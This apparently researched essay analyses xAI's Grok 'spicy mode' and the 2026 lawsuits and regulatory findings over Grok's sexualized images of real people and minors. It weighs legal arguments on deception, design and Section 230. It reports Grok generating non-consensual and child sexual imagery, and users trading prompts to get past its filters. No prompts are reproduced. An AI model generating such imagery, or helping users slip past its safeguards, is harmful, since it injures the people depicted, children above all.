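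SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026 is the last clear sign that the company itself was using the name. In the passage PC Gamer quoted, SpaceX lists "'Spicy' Imagine Mode" among the features its AI products "offer". SpaceX also listed "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" as a risk, according to Gizmodo. So xAI kept the mode through all three rounds of restrictions, and its parent company knew the risks.

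Removing the mode would probably have been expensive, because "well over half" of Grok's traffic was reportedly sexual (Bell, 2026, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*). Herald Business reported that the reliance on adult content had caused disagreement inside the company.

xAI spent the summer making Grok better at editing photographs. Musk presented new tools for retouching pictures, changing their style and removing backgrounds in July, as reported by Дорошенко, in *Grok Imagine навчився переодягати людей та малювати мерч*, a Ukrainian article whose title announces that Grok Imagine has learned to change people's clothes. In August the company released Imagine Image 2.0, with more precise editing, on the web and in the iPhone app, according to iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026). Changing a jacket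 in a photograph is an ordinary and useful thing to do. It also takes the same technical ability as undressing someone, so the difference depends on filters and rules. xAI's August policy forbids undressing real people but still allows sexual content in general.

On 14 November 2026 xAI added image and video creation to the main Grok assistant. It announced no new prices, usage limits or list of countries, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026), and did not say that the separate Imagine tool would close. The merger could matter for safety because in August 2025 xAI withheld Spicy from uploaded photographs by restricting one menu item, and users can easily get around that kind of rule by typing the same request into a chat.

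xAI therefore still permits the sexual content that Spicy was built to produce, for invented adults. It is less certain whether the menu still has an option called Spicy, because the company does not seem to have publicly confirmed the name since May. Websites that advertise a "Grok spicy mode" are not reliable evidence, since other businesses run many of them.

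## Spicy mode as evidence in lawsuits and official findings

American officials began citing spicy mode within weeks of the scandal because it helps show intent, which is usually hard to prove. A company can explain a failed filter as an accident, but not a labeled menu option that its employees designed, named and advertised. However, the preset is hard to connect to the pictures of real women and children on X, because people mostly made those by typing requests to @Grok.

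Most of the government cases rest on consumer-protection law, which forbids businesses to deceive customers or treat them unfairly.

| Proceeding | Law | Part spicy mode plays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's letter, 16 January 2026 | State laws on sexual deepfakes, CSAM and unfair competition | Evidence that xAI used explicit content to market Grok | No state lawsuit by 23 November |
| Letter from 35 attorneys general, January 2026 | A set of demands, not a lawsuit | Example of explicit content built in on purpose | Virginia and Oregon later sued |
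| Tennessee teenagers' class action, March 2026 | Civil claims over the making of CSAM | Alleged means of sexualizing real people's pictures | In federal court in California |
| Baltimore's suit, 24 March 2026 | City Consumer Protection Ordinance | Marketing evidence, some of it from a doubtful website | In Baltimore's circuit court |
| Virginia's suit, 23 November 2026 | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | A marketed mode "built to produce nudity" | Just filed |
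| Oregon's suit, 23 November 2026 | Oregon Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Part of an effort to stand out from competitors | Just filed |

### The two January letters

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing non-consensual sexual images and CSAM. His office had also complained that xAI used spicy mode as a marketing point. The letter could not itself compel xAI to comply, but xAI could not later claim that it was unaware of the state's objections. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) described those two states' suits as the first by any state over the issue, so California had not sued by late November.

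Later in January, 35 attorneys general developed the argument about design in a letter to xAI. They wrote that the ability to create non-consensual intimate images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", a line quoted in the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. According to *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, they conceded that other AI platforms had similar problems and that outside "bad actors" were involved. But they wrote that Grok "merits special attention" because there was evidence that it had promoted such images and made them easy to produce. They gave spicy mode as an example of explicit content that xAI had deliberately included in its models.

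That argument goes further than the evidence. Spicy mode shows that xAI wanted Grok to make nude images, but not that it wanted nude images of people who had not agreed to them. In August 2025, xAI kept the preset from working on uploaded photographs, which suggests that it did not want such images. But the restriction also hurts xAI's case, because the company must have had some idea of what would happen without it.

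According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, the attorneys general demanded that xAI make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual sexual images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content. The first demand is close to impossible to meet with a model that can draw nude adults and edit photographs. The last is the most practical because it needs only a setting and a check that Grok follows it.

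### The teenagers' suit and Baltimore's

In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in a federal court in California, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into CSAM. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the case as a possible test of the law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post. The plaintiffs' allegation that spicy mode worked on real people's pictures conflicts with the results of a test that consumer groups ran in August 2025. Their main claim does not depend on that allegation, because a sexualized photograph of a real child is just as harmful whether or not spicy mode produced it. Without spicy mode, they would mainly lose evidence of what xAI intended.

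xAI has tried to get one of the California class actions moved to Texas. The company also asked a judge in San José to halt the suit, which four people had brought, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The judge refused both requests around the end of September, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. Press accounts leave it unclear whether this is the teenagers' suit with another plaintiff added or the class action that women filed in January.

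Baltimore sued a week after the teenagers did. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) asks for civil penalties and an injunction. *City of Baltimore Sues Over Grok AI's Role* (2026), from the city's outside lawyers at DiCello Levitt, argues that the companies broke the ordinance in how they designed, marketed and deployed Grok. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the city alleges that xAI deceptively promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people.

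#### The grok-imagine.art quotations

Some of the marketing Baltimore cites as evidence may not be xAI's. The city quotes promises about "Spicy Mode" from the website grok-imagine.art and attributes them to xAI. It is unclear who runs the site. Other businesses run many of the sites that advertise a "Grok spicy mode", and anyone can register a domain that contains a product's name.

The site's ownership matters because a company is normally responsible for its own advertising and advertising it pays for, but not for claims made by an unrelated party using its brand. If a third party wrote those passages, they aren't evidence of what xAI promised, and xAI's lawyers will use the mistake to cast doubt on the rest of the complaint. Baltimore could settle the question by demanding records of who registered the domain and who collects the site's payments.

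The city does not need the quotations, because there are other sources whose authorship is not in doubt, though they are less colorful than a sales page. An xAI employee wrote before the launch that Imagine had "a spicy mode that can do nudity", and Musk promoted the tool for days. SpaceX's prospectus lists the mode among its products' features.

### What Virginia and Oregon allege

Virginia and Oregon coordinated their suits, and both hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's former attorney general. Stanciuc reports that the company had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

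Virginia filed in a state court in Richmond. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each "willful violation", an order against further violations, and whatever the companies gained from the conduct. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. Ten thousand violations would cost $25 million, and a million would cost $2.5 billion. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says "millions of Virginians" with X accounts were misled, which suggests the state may want to count each misled user as a violation.

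Oregon's case, in Multnomah County Circuit Court, is broader. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that the state accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features, failing to disclose known risks, and engaging in practices it calls "unconscionable". Oregon values the claim at a minimum of more than $1 million, and it has demanded a jury trial, where it will ask for specific penalties.

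Virginia's argument has five premises:

1. Most major AI developers design their products so that people cannot use them to make sexualized images.
2. xAI removed or declined to adopt such safeguards.
3. It did this to gain users for a product that was behind its competitors.
4. It marketed a mode made to produce nudity.
5. xAI and X told consumers that they were protected, which was false.

### How well the premises hold up

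Virginia correctly describes what competitors tried to do but overstates how well they succeeded, since people also used ChatGPT and Gemini to put clothed women in bikinis. Oregon's version is easier to defend because it names specific precautions as standard, including adequate red-teaming before release (having testers try to break the system), filters on requests and results, independent evaluations, and monitoring of how users get around restrictions.

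To prove that xAI "stripped out" safeguards, Virginia has to show that the company once had them. Its best evidence may be The Washington Post's report that xAI first told staff to skip sexual material when labeling data, but had changed that instruction by the summer of 2025. Virginia also quotes xAI's published instruction to Grok to "assume good intent", but that governed the chatbot, and xAI had separate filters. Because those filters existed, Oregon's claim that they were inadequate fits the evidence better than its attorney general's remark about "non-existent safety measures".

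Rankin reports that Virginia also says Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025. The @Grok account had been making pictures since March and editing them since about April. If anything, the later date weakens Virginia's case, because it leaves out about eight months of requests from which xAI could have learned how people were using the tool.

Oregon cites new figures on xAI's reports of suspected child exploitation. Since the start of 2025, xAI has sent more than 135,000 reports to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs, but fewer than 13,500 of them, or less than 10 percent, initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. xAI appears to have kept its promise to report suspected material, but in a way that was often useless to the police.

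A second figure is weaker evidence. According to Silverman, X Corp. and xAI together filed 116,850 reports of child exploitation in December 2025 and 220,234 the next month. Oregon treats this 88 percent increase as evidence of Grok's poor safeguards, but X Corp. also reports child exploitation that has nothing to do with Grok. Reports can rise because there is more abuse, because a company searches harder, or because users report the same picture repeatedly. To support its claim, Oregon would need to separate the reports about Grok's images from the rest.

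The claim about motive is plausible. Grok trailed ChatGPT badly in downloads, and former employees described a push to make people spend more time with it. A lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, may add evidence about what managers knew. Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) mainly alleges retaliation and wrongful dismissal. Kim's warnings may not have been about images, so his testimony might help the states only with the general charge that xAI gave safety a low priority.

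Virginia can easily prove that xAI marketed nudity, since the company's own people said so. Its use of xAI's 2023 slogan about "spicy questions" is weaker, because that announcement was about politics and manners. The states also need to be careful in describing what spicy mode did. Stanciuc writes that, according to the states, it could turn an existing photograph of a person into sexual or nude material. Silverman's account of Oregon's complaint describes a mode that animated AI-generated images, which is narrower and agrees better with the August 2025 test. *Attorney General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, makes the safer claim that Grok as a whole altered photographs.

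#### Were the assurances false?

Among the assurances the states rely on are X's professed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and xAI's policies prohibiting it. Companies can defend such statements fairly easily, because a company that prohibits something is promising to punish it, not guaranteeing that it will never happen. Courts also often treat vague boasts as puffery, sales talk that no reasonable customer would rely on. The states can answer that consumers reasonably expect a company with a zero-tolerance policy not to produce child sexual exploitation material itself.

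On 14 January 2026, X announced that it had stopped @Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Virginia calls the statements about these changes "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because the standalone app and website could still make sexualized images. The announcement was about @Grok, so this example does not show that it was literally false. But consumer law also covers true statements that leave a misleading impression, and many readers, including some journalists, took the announcement to cover all of Grok.

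Fontana and colleagues' finding that @Grok was still sexualizing real people in February and March would help Virginia more, but the state would have to count only the kind of picture X said it had stopped. Virginia would also have to show that the measures did not work when X announced them, since users could have found ways around them later.

The mid-January announcement could not have misled people about the pictures Grok had already made at New Year. For those pictures, the states depend on the older, vaguer promises or on claims about how the companies designed the product.

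### Selling Grok as both unrestricted and safe

The states' two main accusations are in tension. If xAI prominently advertised Grok as the chatbot without the usual limits, it is hard to argue that the company tricked people into thinking Grok had them. Customers who pay for a "spicy mode" also have little reason to complain about being shown nudity.

The states' best answer is that xAI and X were addressing different people. Users looking for sexual videos heard about Spicy. A woman who posted holiday photographs on X may never have opened Grok Imagine, and X had given her a set of rules against abuse. Jones describes the victims of the deception as account holders who received "false reassurances that their data and images would be safe on the platform". On this view, xAI's frankness with the first group does not undo the deception of the second, and makes it worse, because the company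 was selling one group a product that endangered the other.

The two messages also covered different material. xAI advertised freedom to make sexual images in general but prohibited CSAM and pornographic likenesses of real people, so someone could believe both messages. The states therefore have to prove that the promised limits failed badly enough to make the promise false, which again depends on the evidence about filters.

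Oregon can also avoid the problem by alleging a failure to disclose known risks, which does not require a false promise of safety. In its May 2026 prospectus, SpaceX warned investors about "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", and Oregon can ask why people who post photographs on X did not get an equally clear warning. The prospectus came after the scandal, so it cannot prove what the companies knew in 2025. The Consumer Federation of America's August 2025 letter to regulators is better evidence of an early public warning, though Oregon must still show that xAI knew of it.

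The attorneys general sometimes conflate these arguments. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, says xAI considered the lack of safety measures "a feature, not a bug" and promoted it as "spicy mode" (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*). But xAI promoted nudity, which is different from a lack of safeguards. In court, Oregon will have to prove that the safeguards failed, separately from the existence of the mode.

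### xAI's defense

xAI says that the people who made the images are to blame. In a statement that Silverman quotes at length, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it and explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said users had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively" to get around its safeguards. Classifiers check every request before Grok makes a picture and every result afterwards, according to the statement, and xAI closes accounts and contacts the police where appropriate. It wants offenders prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law".

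Much of this is reasonable. Someone who uses Grok to sexualize a child's photograph does something seriously wrong, and better filters would not make that person innocent. No filter catches everything, so a court should not infer from a single bad image that xAI was careless.

The claim that users deliberately evaded the restrictions fits some much better than others. Some users traded prompts for getting past them, and Virginia accuses the companies of failing to fix those weaknesses promptly. But much of the abuse at New Year consisted of plain requests to put people in bikinis, which Grok had been granting since the spring. The statement also says the protections are meant to block "explicit images of minors or real people". An image in which Grok has put a woman in a bikini may not count as explicit, so xAI's defense can be accurate without addressing the most common complaint.

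xAI also says it acted promptly when it found misuse "earlier this year". Two weeks passed between Musk's bikini post and the limits of 14 January. Two weeks might be a respectable time in which to fix an unexpected fault, but 404 Media had reported this one in May 2025.

xAI took its argument about users to court in July 2026, when it sued a user over CSAM made with Grok, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). To win, xAI presumably has to say that Grok produced illegal material, which is awkward for a company defending its safeguards elsewhere. The user's guilt would not clear xAI, because two parties can be responsible for the same harm. American product law generally expects manufacturers to guard against misuse they can foresee.

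xAI's terms of service are its other defense. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued in New York over images of herself, and xAI sued her in Texas for $75,000, arguing that its terms required her to bring disputes in Tarrant County, as CNN reported. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to halt the transfer to Texas of what appears to be her case, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). That argument should be much less useful against Virginia and Oregon, which are enforcing their own laws and are not suing as Grok customers.

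### Does Section 230 cover images Grok makes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main protection for American platforms. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a defamatory message on X, the victim can generally sue the user but not X. The protection does not apply when the company is itself the content provider, which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material.

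xAI can argue that a user supplies both the photograph and the idea, and that Grok is only a tool, like photo-editing software. St. Clair's lawyers argue that material Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge. St. Clair has the better argument. A request of a few words does not contain a picture, and xAI's model has to produce the body, the clothing, the pose and the light. The words "in part" make it difficult for xAI to escape by pointing to the user's share.

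The argument is strongest when Grok adds nudity nobody asked for, as in the Taylor Swift video, because the offensive part then came from the model. It is also strong for images posted by @Grok, because that is the company's own account. A user who downloads an edited photograph and posts it later has made a separate choice to publish, and X would have a better claim to protection for hosting that post. A court could therefore hold xAI liable for generating an image but not hold X liable for hosting a user's copy.

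No reported ruling seems to have settled this for Grok's images. The nearest decisions concern other products:

- Judge John Mendez ruled for Musk and X against a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes. Mendez reasoned that the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos", according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. xAI could not say that of pictures its own model had drawn.
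- In February 2026 a California judge tentatively rejected TikTok's use of Section 230 against the state's claim that its design is addictive, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). That supports suits about design, but the ruling was provisional and did not involve AI-generated content.

Virginia and Oregon may be able to avoid much of the dispute over Section 230. The law does not protect a company's statements about its own product, so it does not protect X's announcement. Claims that xAI should have built Grok differently are more vulnerable to a Section 230 defense, because xAI can argue that they are really complaints about what users made. The states therefore have a practical reason to emphasize deception, even though their evidence about design is in some ways stronger.

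#### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota has taken a more direct approach, with a law that prohibits websites and apps from offering nudification technology. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI sued to block the law in late July, days before it took effect. Providing the tool is itself the violation, so it doesn't matter whether the company promised safety or advertised a spicy mode. Fines can reach $500,000 per violation, 200 times the amount Virginia is seeking.

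*Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused in early September to suspend the law while the case continued. Frank found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms strongly favored the state. He left open whether the law violates the First Amendment. The Justice Department supported xAI, and some free-speech groups, including Minnesota's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, thought parts of the law's wording went too far. xAI could still win, so the ruling is weaker support for such bans than the headlines suggest.

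Frank's order also overstates an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It describes about three million "photorealistic sexualized images" from the first 11 days after the launch of a one-click editing tool. The center's estimate counted images that @Grok posted, not edits made with the tool, and covered a period that began several days after the tool appeared. The scale was enormous either way, but a court deciding what the tool did will need evidence about the edits made with it.

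### Findings outside the United States

European regulators have examined design more than marketing. In January 2026, Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation of X that included whether the company had assessed the risks to its users. The European Commission began formal proceedings that month over the risks of adding Grok's functions to X. Neither appears to have issued a decision that depends on the spicy preset. Their laws let them examine whether a platform prepared properly for a dangerous feature without first proving that its advertising misled anyone.

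The Privacy Commissioner of Canada went further in June 2026, criticizing both companies after an investigation. The Commissioner's report is stronger evidence of the facts than the American complaints, which so far present only the plaintiffs' side. Privacy law also doesn't require an explanation of how xAI could advertise permissiveness and still deceive people about safety. The test is whether a company had a valid basis for using somebody's personal information, and a photograph of an identifiable woman is her personal information even if she is fully dressed.

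The Commissioner criticized how xAI and X Corp. handled consent and assessed risk, both of which the companies controlled. Neither a ban in the terms of service nor the prosecution of users answers these criticisms. They would also apply if xAI had never offered spicy mode.
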